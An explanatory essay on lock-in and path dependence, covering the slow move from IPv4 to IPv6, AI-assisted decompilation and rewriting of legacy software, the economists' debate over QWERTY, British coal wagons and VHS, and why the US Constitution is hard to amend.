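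Network address translation (NAT) has removed most of the urgency of moving to IPv6 by letting many devices share one IPv4 address. A home router, for example, sends all its devices' traffic from a single address and keeps a table to match each reply to the right device. By 2024, an average of about seven devices shared each address. A provider can install NAT without coordinating with anyone, whereas IPv6 is of little use until others have it too. APNIC found that IPv4 addresses were selling for a stable $30 to $40 each in 2024, which does not suggest a severe shortage.

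Early attempts to connect IPv4 and IPv6 probably made matters worse. One method, 6to4, wrapped IPv6 traffic inside IPv4 traffic and failed on 20% to 30% of connections. Another method failed on about 40%. Many people concluded that IPv6 itself was unreliable.

Past investment also explains part of the delay. A provider that has already paid for a working IPv4 network saves nothing by replacing it, while a new company has to buy a network either way. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) observes that newer companies have often chosen IPv6 as their main protocol, most notably the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio. Both groups had the same technology available, so the difference is fairly good evidence that existing networks were holding the older companies back.

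*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users on IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. APNIC's figure a few weeks later was 42%, because it weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. Adoption varies widely between countries. Ford gives 73% for France and 72% for India, but 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. Brazil reached 60% in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

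Estimates of IPv6 use are quite different by other measures. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush objects that IPv6 accounts for only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect to one another. That figure probably understates IPv6 use, because video companies keep copies of popular material inside providers' networks, and traffic from those copies never crosses an exchange.

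Among websites, 54.27% of 5.3 million hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6 in August 2026, up from 41.35% in January 2022. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of the increase to a few large hosting companies that switched IPv6 on for their customers. This is a different way around the coordination problem, because the hosting companies made the decision for website owners, who never had to agree among themselves.

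Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, doubts that the transition from IPv4 to IPv6 needs to finish. A 2024 trend line through APNIC's data showed IPv6 adoption reaching 100% only in late 2045, assuming nothing changed in the meantime. But Huston (2026) argues in *IPv6* that the last few networks can't delay everyone else forever, because at some point providers will decide that enough of the internet has moved and drop IPv4 anyway.

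Some networks have begun to do without IPv4 internally. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* that Google began testing clusters of computers in November 2026 that use only IPv6 and reach older services through a translator. The demand came from large AI systems, which can use up a company's private IPv4 addresses before they run short of computing power.

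### Choosing a way out

Switching all users to a new system on a single date makes sense when the old and new systems cannot coexist, provided someone has authority over all the users. Its great advantage is that it completes the transition at once. When the two systems can run side by side, a single date exposes everyone to the same risk on the same day for little benefit, and nobody could enforce one on today's internet.

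Adapters let people move to a new system at different times, but they also make it easier not to move. NAT, for example, lets many devices share one IPv4 address, and it has probably delayed IPv6 more than any opponent could have. The translators in Google's clusters have the opposite effect because they let a network leave IPv4 while others stay. Anyone who builds an adapter would do well to consider whether people will find it easier to stay on the old system or move to the new one.

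Imitating the old design is the best choice when the obstacle is equipment or software whose owners will never take part in the decision, because the owners don't have to do anything. The drawback is that the new design has to keep the outward form of the old one, perhaps permanently.

Announcing an end of support shifts the burden of delay onto users who don't upgrade. This works only if those users need what the maintainers supply and the maintainers are willing to let some of them suffer. Python's developers could wait eleven years to end support for Python 2 because few people were in danger from an old version. A deadline is also more effective once users have a workable way to switch. If support had ended in 2010, when many libraries had not yet converted to Python 3, many users might have maintained Python 2 together themselves.

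### Why interfaces become the fixed part

Engineers try to avoid these troubles by building systems from modules, which are groups of parts that interact with the rest of the system only through an interface. If any of 100 parts can affect any other, 4,950 pairs might interfere. Dividing the parts into ten modules of ten leaves 450 pairs of parts within modules and 45 pairs of modules, a tenth as many in total. An engineer who changes one part then has to consider only the nine others in its module, as long as the module's interface behaves as before.

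Sweden's railways were a separate module from its roads in this sense, and its trams were not.

The internet's modular design has made it easier to extend, but has also made its central protocol harder to replace. Since 1983, engineers have replaced telephone lines with fibre and added several generations of mobile network without rewriting the programs people use, and programmers have added the web and video calls without replacing any cables. They could work independently because the Internet Protocol, which sits between the networks and the programs, stayed the same. But everything they built relied on that protocol, so each addition made it harder to change.

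In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas advised designers to hide inside a module any decision that they might later want to revise. The length of an internet address was such a decision, but it was exposed to every router and a great many programs. The designers had little chance of knowing that they would want to change it. People have to settle an interface early so that others can start work, when they know least about how others will use it.

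Replacement is even harder because users also come to rely on behavior that isn't documented, a pattern known as Hyrum's law. Encryption is one of the few effective remedies. QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much web traffic, encrypts most of its control information, so the network equipment between sender and receiver can't read it or come to depend on it.

A fixed interface can also become less important without anyone removing it. Huston points out that internet services now depend more on names than on addresses. One server with a single address can host a huge number of websites, because the browser sends the site's name with each request. If devices no longer need permanent addresses of their own, a bad addressing scheme can stay in use longer, and replacing it brings less benefit.

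### Rewriting old software with AI

An organisation that wants to replace an old program often can't read it. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into the machine code that computers run. If the source code is lost and the programmers who wrote it have retired, the organisation can still run the program but can hardly change it.

Hobbyists have long faced this problem with video games, whose publishers rarely release the source code. Volunteers reconstructed it by hand, and a moderately sized game took a team several years. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had fallen apart. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reports that the site's administrator wrote that recent models were much better at following complicated instructions.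 Koebler gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example.

GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes an AI system that reconstructed 74% of the functions in a benchmark, and then 51% of a Game Boy Advance game from 2001. More recent models do better on related work. Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026) reports results from a set of OpenAI tasks that involve understanding compiled programs. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of them on one attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four.

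The games suit AI particularly well because a computer can check the result. In a "matching" reconstruction, the new source code has to compile into exactly the same bytes as the original game. An AI agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again without supervision, for hours if necessary. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* stresses this automatic check, but also credits better tools and the five or six years of work that volunteers had already put into many of the games.

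In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis had to work out which compiler had produced a snowboarding game before running the check, because another compiler would turn the same source code into different bytes.

A matching reconstruction also avoids the problem of Hyrum's law, because a program with identical bytes behaves identically, even in ways that nobody documented. The owner gains source code that people can read, but the program itself has not yet changed. As soon as someone improves it, the bytes will differ, and comparing them will no longer prove that the behaviour is the same.

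After that, the best available test is to give the old and new programs the same input and compare their outputs. TechSpot suggests that this could work for a bank's overnight processing. Although it is a good test for common cases, it can easily miss rare ones. If a forgotten rule applies to one transaction in a million, a trial with 100,000 transactions would miss it about 90% of the time. The bank would need about three million transactions to have a 95% chance of encountering the rule at least once.

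Results for business systems have been less impressive so far. *From Black Box to Blueprint* describes consultants who used AI to figure out how an old business system worked from its compiled files, without source code or experts to ask. They estimated that the full job would take up to 20 people six months. The client hired another firm, so nobody learned how well the consultants' method would work on the whole system.

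A system's existing tests may not be a reliable guide to replacing it. In *The Archaeologist's Copilot*, an AI tool examined an old Java program and found that its author had essentially written Perl and forced it into Java's form. A single misspelt label could crash the program. One of the findings is headed "Lying Tests". If an AI agent works only until all the tests pass, its work will be no more reliable than those tests.

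In *AI Can Rewrite Code But It Cannot Recover Intent*, the consulting firm Forrester argues that old business software is full of undocumented rules and workarounds, and that teams that miss them have to redo expensive work. The difficulty is real, although Forrester sells advice to companies that face it. Engineers can see from the old code that it rounds a payment down, but not whether a law required that or whether someone made a mistake in 1987 that customers now expect.

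AI can also write a new system from scratch. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (2026), Matt Suiche describes an AI-written operating system core, modelled on that of Windows, that starts up and passes all its own tests. It is still a long way from a replacement for Windows, which would have to run decades of other companies' programs, including those that rely on undocumented behaviour. Suiche sees verification as the limit on how much critical software AI can rewrite.

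Lock-in could nevertheless weaken for ordinary customers if software becomes cheap to clone. Koebler reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design programs appeared within a few days in October 2026. A clone that looks like the original lets people keep using their skills, and one that opens their old files lets them keep their work. Everyone then has to preserve the file format, even if they replace the program. The clones' legal position is unclear, and so is whether businesses will trust them.

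As code gets easier to write, agreement may even become harder, because people who can quickly produce their own version have less need to settle on a common one. The administrator of decomp.dev, for example, complained of "hostile forks", in which someone takes a group's unfinished work, completes it with AI and releases a separate version.

Working software is not enough to replace a system when many parties must agree to switch. The main operating systems fully supported IPv6 for years while most internet providers ignored it. AI could reduce the labour of converting a network, and some providers would then move sooner. But a provider whose customers can already reach everything through shared IPv4 addresses would still gain very little by going first.

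## Does lock-in leave people with worse systems than they could have had?

Each internet provider that stays with IPv4 may be making a sensible choice, yet the internet as a whole could be worse off than if they had all moved to IPv6 years ago. Economists have argued since 1990 about how often this happens. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur had described cases where a market seemed to have settled on an inferior design. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence and found very little of it convincing.

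The dispute had practical consequences, because a government has more reason to intervene if markets often get stuck with bad standards. In the mid-1990s, opponents of a settlement between Microsoft and the US government submitted a court brief that used lock-in arguments, including the story of the QWERTY keyboard.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), separated three claims that they thought other writers had run together:

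- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and be none the worse for it.
- **Second-degree:** people later find that another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time, and changing now would cost more than it is worth.
- **Third-degree:** a better outcome is, or once was, within reach. Somebody knew or could have found out that the alternative was worth more than the cost of getting it, and people still ended up with the worse design.

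Liebowitz and Margolis regard only third-degree cases as market failures, and they call the inefficiency in them "remediable". They count every cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to move together. If a million people would each gain $10 from a new standard, but organising the change would cost $15 million, they would consider the old standard efficient.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect remediable errors to be rare because each one is a chance to make money. Someone who sees that a neglected technology is better can buy the rights to it and profit by selling it cheaply at first. The owner of the better technology can also afford to outbid the owner of the worse one. They apply this to Arthur's example of an inferior technology that wins, in which 100 adopters get a total of 1,450 from the inferior technology and 1,750 from the better one. (Their article prints the second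 figure as 2,090, but the payoffs they describe add up to 1,750.) The market can still go wrong, but only if the people who know about the better technology fail to profit from it and adopters know hardly anything beyond their own immediate payoff.

### The case against QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, who patented his typewriter in 1868, arranged its letters partly to stop the mechanism jamming. That mechanism soon went out of use, but the layout, QWERTY, survived. In David's account, which Puffert summarises, it survived largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY before other layouts. Office managers bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout.

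In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard layout that was supposed to be much faster. David repeated a claim, based on a wartime US Navy study, that retraining a typist on it paid for itself within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) still mentions the Navy's reported gain of about 74%.

Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the study and eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for general readers in *Reason*, reports that 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, after 83 hours of training on Dvorak keyboards. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

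However, the Navy's researchers compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hid much of the QWERTY group's improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut that group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak also owned the patent on his keyboard, was serving in the Navy as its leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and by one account ran the experiment himself.

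That account came from Earle Strong, who ran a more careful trial for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and the government kept QWERTY.

Strong's trial has its own weaknesses. It included only ten typists, and Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Strong was also testing whether to retrain existing typists, not which layout a beginner should learn.

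### How much better is Dvorak?

Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, told Puffert that it was about 10%. Some simple arithmetic shows what these figures mean for someone who already types on QWERTY and would need 100 hours to retrain:

| Dvorak's speed advantage | Typing needed to win back 100 hours | Time needed at one hour per working day |
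|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,100 hours | 20 years |
| 6% | 1,770 hours | 7 years |
| 10% | 1,100 hours | 4.4 years |

A professional who types for six hours a day would make up the retraining time in about nine months if Dvorak were 10% faster, but would need more than three years if it were 2% faster. These estimates overstate the case for Dvorak because they assume that typists gain the full advantage after 100 hours of retraining. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had reached only 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. A typist who spent the same time practising on QWERTY would probably get faster too.

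Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted the Navy's figures because employers did not retrain their typists. By those figures, retraining would have returned about 2,200% a year, which firms with large typing pools would hardly have turned down. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objects that such reasoning is circular because it assumes that markets correct their failures, then treats the lack of a correction as proof that nothing had failed. The objection is a good one when the gain is small, since an employer could easily overlook a 5% return or lose it when newly trained typists left for other firms. It is much harder to believe that every large employer overlooked a return of 2,200%.

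### Why did QWERTY win?

Researchers have not settled whether lock-in leaves people with worse systems. Popular histories attribute QWERTY's success to an 1888 typing contest in Cincinnati, which Frank McGurrin won on a QWERTY Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found that such contests were common and that typists on other layouts did well in them. Thomas Osborne, for example, reached 126 words a minute on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Yasuoka (2016) adds that McGurrin's opponent, usually described as a hunt-and-peck typist, typed with eight fingers.

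But David's explanation depended much more on typing schools than on the contest. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves. Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over. Liebowitz and Margolis also inferred that manufacturers switched to QWERTY because it worked best, although manufacturers would also have had reason to switch if QWERTY had more trained typists. David's evidence that it had more is suggestive at best.

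QWERTY is probably a slightly worse layout that most people who already know it are right to keep. This conclusion is much weaker than the original story, but it is mostly consistent with David's claim about history.

### Britain's small coal wagons

The case for waste is stronger for the small wagons that carried Britain's coal until well into the twentieth century. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen called them "silly little bobtailed carriages" and blamed their survival on the terminals, tracks and sidings that companies had built to suit them.

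Ownership made the problem worse. Many of the wagons belonged to collieries and coal merchants, an arrangement that had also suited the railways in the mid-nineteenth century. Regulations protected these owners by requiring the railways either to carry their wagons, however antiquated, at set rates or to pay heavy compensation.

The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The investment would have returned about 24% a year, counting the costs and benefits to everyone. Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, explains why the railways didn't make this investment. They couldn't modernise gradually, because the parts of the system were interrelated and the savings would come only once most of the old wagons had gone. Replacing everything at once meant compensating the wagons'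 owners.

Having to pay compensation can deter a company from making a good investment. Suppose a railway can save £24 a year by spending £100 on new wagons and sidings, a return of 24%. If it must also pay the collieries £200 in compensation, its return falls to 8%. The payment costs the country as a whole nothing, because the collieries receive the money, but the railway may well decide not to invest.

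Van Vleck defends the small wagons in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* (1997), arguing that they could take a small load close to the final customer, which saved on expensive delivery by road. Scott replied that few customers benefited from such small deliveries, and Van Vleck answered with *In Defense (Again) of "Silly Little Bobtailed" Coal Wagons* (1999). According to Puffert, Van Vleck's estimates of the possible savings are lower than Scott's mostly because Van Vleck assumes that regulations and wagon ownership would stay the same, while Scott's figures depend on changing both.

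Scott's 1999 comment, *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons*, concludes that the high sunk costs of the existing wagons and infrastructure outweighed the savings. This is hard to reconcile with the 24% return in Scott's figures, unless the comment refers to the railways' own accounts.

A remedy seems to have come less quickly than Puffert says after the state took over the railways and the collieries in the late 1940s. British Railways went on ordering short steel wagons that held 16 tons, and eventually had more than 300,000 of them. Collieries and their customers still had loading equipment and sidings that suited the old dimensions. Trains of large hoppers that could load and unload on the move arrived only in the 1960s. Removing the ownership rules took away a serious obstacle, but the wagons, loading equipment and sidings still depended on one another.

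Whether the waste was remediable in the critics' sense depends on the cost of changing the rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate. Puffert argues the case is a problem for Liebowitz and Margolis either way. If changing the rules was worth the cost, the case is the example of third-degree path dependence they asked for. If it wasn't, their second-degree category includes some very large losses, and they are wrong to treat it as uninteresting.

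### Video recorders and nuclear reactors

The contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats gives less support to David and Arthur. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years, but by mid-1979 VHS was outselling it there by more than two to one. Arthur tentatively suggested that the market might have picked the worse format, since many people believed Betamax had the better picture. But Liebowitz and Margolis report that *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture in two of its reviews, preferred Betamax in one, and found no difference in another. VHS also had a bigger cassette and could record for longer, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a whole film or football game.

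Increasing returns still played a part. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Video rental shops, which Arthur had emphasised, came too late to explain how VHS got ahead, though they help explain why Sony finally gave up on Betamax.

Nuclear power is harder to judge. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The US Navy developed this design for submarines. Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this early start, and the experience engineers gained from it, let light-water reactors beat designs that might have been better.

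Other designs had powerful backers too. Britain and France promoted reactors that used gas and graphite for 15 years but sold the last one in 1967, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Britain chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American light-water design. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* notes that critics have ranked this among the worst decisions of any British government.

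These failures don't refute Cowan, because a good design that started late might have failed in the same way. Settling the matter would require knowing how well gas-cooled reactors would work after as much development as light-water reactors have had. Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same difficulty about electric cars. If engineers had spent the century improving batteries, electric cars might have been better than petrol cars by the 1990s, but nobody can prove or disprove this.

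### The replies to Liebowitz and Margolis

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, complains that the critics' definition of third-degree path dependence almost guarantees that they won't find any. The definition requires that people keep a system even though they know they would gain by switching, after accounting for every cost of the switch, and rational people would not do that for long.

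David's more important objection is that an earlier decision may have created the cost of leaving a system, which Liebowitz and Margolis accept as a good reason to stay. One of his examples is the millennium bug. Many programs stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900, and David had expected the repairs to cost about $300 billion. Paying for repairs was the right decision once the programs were in use, but some of that money was the deferred cost of choices that might have been trivial to make differently at the start.

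David thinks people usually could not have known in advance which system would turn out better. Remington's engineers did not imagine touch typing when they finished their keyboard, and neither Sony nor the makers of VHS foresaw how important film rental would become. The history of railway gauges suggests that people have some foresight, though far from enough. In a review quoted in Klein's *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (2010), Dan Bogart finds that railway builders understood increasing returns and tried to lock in the gauges they preferred. They did not have the perfect foresight that an extreme version of the critics' argument would require.

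Liebowitz and Margolis can accept most of this and classify it as second-degree path dependence. They want to know when a government could improve on the market, while David and Puffert mainly want to explain how things came to be as they are. The two sides are closer on policy than they sound. David would have governments delay an irreversible commitment until people know more about the alternatives, provided that waiting doesn't do too much harm. He doesn't want governments to choose which system wins.

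Puffert adds that people care about more than total efficiency. If VHS and Betamax had been equally good, the winner would have mattered little to viewers but a great deal to Sony. The three degrees do not account for losses like Sony's.

### Telling harmful lock-in from a design that works

People would still choose some old designs even if nobody already used them. VHS meets that standard fairly well, and QWERTY probably falls just short of it.

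If another design would be better, the gain should be compared with the cost of switching for everyone affected, excluding payments that only move money from one party to another. On the Spanish transport ministry's figures, converting the Iberian-gauge railways would return about 0.2% a year, compared with Scott's figure of 24% for the coal wagons. The comparison should also account for how much the same effort could improve the old design, as Strong did by giving the QWERTY typists extra training.

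If switching looks worthwhile but doesn't happen, there should be an identifiable obstacle. Britain's railways, for instance, had to compensate the wagon owners. A specific obstacle is much better evidence of harmful lock-in than a design's age, and it suggests what to change. If a thorough search finds no obstacle, the estimated gain from switching may be wrong, as it was in the Navy's study of Dvorak.

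Switching may also not be worthwhile today, even though people could easily have avoided the problem earlier with what they knew then. Learning this is too late to help present users, but it could help whoever sets the next standard.

All of this is harder to apply to politics. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Nobody owns a better voting rule, so nobody can profit from promoting it the way the owner of a better video format can. The people who would lose power under a new rule may also be able to block it. And stability can be valuable in itself, as James Madison argued about constitutions.

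## Why is the US Constitution so hard to amend?

A formal amendment changes a constitution's text through the procedure set out in that text. The United States last proposed and ratified an amendment in 1971. Its procedure requires agreement from so many separate bodies that a small minority can block almost any change. But the country adopted four amendments under the same procedure between 1913 and 1920, when some critics thought it was too easy, so the procedure can only partly explain why the Constitution is hard to amend now.

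### Why politics is prone to lock-in

One of Pierson's four reasons why political arrangements tend to reinforce themselves is that political action is mostly collective. A worker with an annoying boss can look for another job without anyone else's agreement, but a state legislator who wants an amendment can't get it unless at least 37 other states want it too. People hesitate to spend effort on a cause that looks lost, which makes it more likely to lose. Expectations of political change in the United States are already low. *Most Americans favor big changes to the political system* (DeSilver and Gramlich, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 77% of Americans said that the political system needed major changes or complete reform, but only 27% were confident that this could happen.

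Politics also involves many institutions whose rules bind even people who dislike them. A voter who dislikes the Electoral College, which formally elects the president, can't switch to another system the way an unhappy Betamax owner could buy a VHS recorder. Campaign staff, lawyers and officials also build careers on knowing the current rules.

People who hold power can use it to keep or extend that power. In 2023, 87% of Americans favoured limiting how many terms a member of Congress can serve. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1995 that neither the states nor Congress could impose such limits by ordinary law. Term limits would therefore require an amendment, which usually starts with a two-thirds vote of the members whose careers it would shorten. This kind of advantage can also grow. In 1889 Dakota Territory entered the Union as two states, which Republicans had pressed for because two states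 would elect four senators instead of two. North and South Dakota now also each have a vote on ratifying every amendment.

Pierson's remaining reason is that politics is hard to understand. A firm with a bad product loses money, but no similar signal shows whether a constitution is working or which clause is at fault. George W. Bush in 2000 and Donald Trump in 2016 won the presidency with fewer popular votes than their opponents, but nobody can be sure who would have won under a national popular vote, because the candidates would have campaigned in different places.

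People who design political rules may also make them hard to change to bind opponents who could soon be in power, or to make their own promises believable. In 1787 the small states had little reason to join a union in which the large states could later vote away their concessions.

### What Article V requires

Article V of the Constitution requires an amendment to be proposed and then ratified. In the usual route, two-thirds of the House and two-thirds of the Senate must approve the same text. If every member votes, that takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president has no formal role. Congress then decides whether state legislatures or specially elected state conventions will consider the proposal, and three-quarters of the states, now 38, must ratify it. Congress has chosen conventions only once, for the amendment that ended Prohibition in 1933.

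Congress often sets a deadline for ratification, usually seven years. Without one, a proposal can stay open indefinitely. The Twenty-seventh Amendment, which delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election, went to the states in 1789. A college student revived it in the 1980s, and enough states had ratified it by 1992.

The states can also start the process. If two-thirds of them (34) ask for a convention to propose amendments, Congress must call one, and 38 states would then have to ratify any amendment it proposed. No such convention has ever met. Supporters and sceptics debated the idea at VthePeople's *Constitutional Convention Conference* at Harvard Law School in October 2026. Article V does not say how many votes each state would have at a convention or whether the states could confine it to one subject. Someone who wants a single amendment may therefore oppose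 a convention for fear of what else it might propose. Still, by the early 1910s so many states had requested a convention on the direct election of senators that Congress had a strong reason to propose that amendment itself.

Article V originally limited amendments on two subjects. Until 1808, no amendment could affect the clauses that protected the import of enslaved people and restricted certain federal taxes. The second limit, which has no end date, prevents a state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming had about 577,000 people at the 2020 census and California had 39.5 million, but each has two senators. An amendment giving Wyoming fewer senators than other states would need the agreement of Wyoming and 37 other states.

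Some lawyers think reformers could get around this with two amendments, the first of which would delete the protection. Richard Albert's *America's Amoral Constitution* goes further, saying that every rule in the Constitution can be amended. Nobody has tried the two-amendment approach, so no court has ruled on it, and the first amendment would still need the votes of many small states.

### Who can stop an amendment

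In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a rule. By the usual route, supporters of an amendment have to win votes in both houses of Congress and in at least 75 state chambers, because 38 states must ratify it and every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers. Opponents can block it by winning in one house of Congress, or in one chamber in each of 13 states.

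The 13 smallest states, which together can block an amendment, had 14.6 million of the country's 331 million inhabitants at the 2020 census, or 4.4%. In 1790, when four of the original 13 states could block an amendment, the four smallest had about 9%. The 38 smallest states have only about 40% of the population, so states where a minority of Americans live could also ratify an amendment, although it would first have to pass the House.

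In practice the smallest states seldom act together, since they include both Vermont and Wyoming, whose politics are very different. Party matters more than size. Democrats and Republicans each control at least one chamber in well over 13 states, so neither party can pass an amendment that the other firmly opposes.

### Did adding states make amendment harder?

It seems obvious that 38 states are harder to persuade than 10. But the larger union also has more states that might say yes. Suppose that each state decides independently and has the same chance of ratifying:

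| Chance that each state ratifies | At least 10 of 13 ratify | At least 38 of 50 ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 1% |
| 70% | 42% | 22% |
| 80% | 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

The share of states that ratify an amendment varies less when there are more states, just as 50 coin tosses are less likely than 13 to give a very uneven result. If each state's chance of ratifying is below about 77%, an amendment usually reaches three-quarters only when more states ratify than expected, which is less likely in a larger union. Above 77%, a larger union makes an amendment less likely to fail because fewer states ratify than expected.

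The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon calculated that a threshold of only 62%, or 31 states, would now be as hard to meet as the original three-quarters rule was with 13 states. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (Albert 2022) cites this as evidence that new states have made amendment much harder. The model above gives nearly the same threshold if each state has a 50% chance of ratifying. At least 10 of 13 states would then ratify 4.6% of the time, and at least 31 of 50 would do so 5.9% of the time. But if each state has a 70% chance of ratifying, the equivalent threshold is 36 states, only two fewer than the present 38.

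States don't decide on amendments fully independently, because the same parties and national events influence all of them. If every state followed the national mood exactly, the number of states would not affect an amendment's chances. The growth of the union has probably hurt divisive amendments most, and those would have struggled even with fewer states.

### Twelve thousand proposals

Members of Congress have introduced more than 12,000 proposed amendments since 1789, and about 0.2% have succeeded. This rate somewhat overstates the difficulty, because members keep reintroducing the same ideas. DeSilver and Gramlich count 52 separate proposals for congressional term limits in the past decade.

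Nearly all unsuccessful amendments have failed in Congress, which has sent only 33 to the states. The states have ratified 27 of those. The states' veto still matters, because members of Congress have little reason to fight for a proposal that they expect 13 states to reject.

The 27 amendments came in bursts:

| Years of ratification | Amendments |
|---|---|
| 1791 | 10 |
| 1795–1804 | 2 |
| 1865–1870 | 3 |
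| 1913–1920 | 4 |
| 1933 | 2 |
| 1951 | 1 |
| 1961–1971 | 4 |
| 1992 | 1 |

Albert divides the Constitution's history into thirds and counts 15, seven and five amendments, which suggests a steady slowdown. If the thirds are exact, the counts are 13, eight and six. But ten of the first 13 are the Bill of Rights, which Congress proposed in 1789 largely to satisfy people who had objected to the original text. Without those ten, the counts are three, eight and six, so the slowdown mostly disappears.

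Apart from the 1992 amendment, which Congress proposed in 1789, the Constitution has not been amended in 55 years. The longest gap between amendments was the 61 years from 1804 to 1865, and it took a civil war to end it. Congress then required most of the defeated Southern states to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before they could regain their seats.

Amendments can also pass very quickly in peacetime. In 1971 Congress and the states took less than six months to lower the voting age to 18. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could set the voting age for federal elections but not for state ones, so many states faced the expense of maintaining two lists of voters. Few veto players wanted to keep an arrangement that had suddenly become a nuisance to them.

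### Rules or culture?

Scholars have tried to measure how far the rules explain the shortage of amendments. Donald Lutz scored the hurdles in 32 national constitutions and added up the points. New Zealand's constitution was the easiest to amend, requiring only a simple majority in a single chamber. The US Constitution was the hardest, harder even than that of Japan, which has never amended its 1947 constitution. A 2026 Pew Research Center ranking of 101 democracies lists only Micronesia's constitution as harder to amend than that of the United States.

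Some countries with strict amendment rules still amend their constitutions often. Arend Lijphart placed Germany in the same top category for rigidity as the United States, yet Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) notes that measures of rigidity often don't match amendment rates. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake and colleagues, 2023) lists six studies that found rigid rules reduce amendment and four that found no effect.

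One of those four, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015), proposed a different cause, "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. Ginsburg and Melton compared many countries' constitutions using a regression, a statistical method for estimating the separate effects of several factors. They included amendment culture alongside the size of the majority required, the number of bodies that must approve and other features of the rules. Since they had no direct measure of amendment culture, they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution. That rate predicted amendments better than the rules did. Constitutions that required larger majorities even tended to have more amendments.

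The United States never managed to amend its previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation. This looks more like the effect of a strict rule than of a national attitude. Any amendment needed the agreement of all 13 states, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat a plan to let Congress tax imports. By Ginsburg and Melton's measure, though, this record means that the United States started with an extreme culture of non-amendment.

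Tsebelis (2025), in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, makes a similar but more general objection. Among democracies that had replaced an earlier constitution, he found that most had kept equally rigid amendment rules. If a country's amendment rate stays the same from one constitution to the next, those rules could be the cause. He also argues that Ginsburg and Melton never properly explain why people deciding on an amendment today should care how often their predecessors amended a different document.

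Tsebelis adds that including the past amendment rate distorts a regression. To show this, he simulated data with effects he had chosen. The past rate and the most important rule both had a true effect of 0.8, but with 100 cases his regression estimated 0.975 for the past rate and 0.1 for the rule. The first error is far too large to be chance, while the second is within the ordinary margin of error. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the method exaggerates the effect of culture than that it hides the effect of rules.

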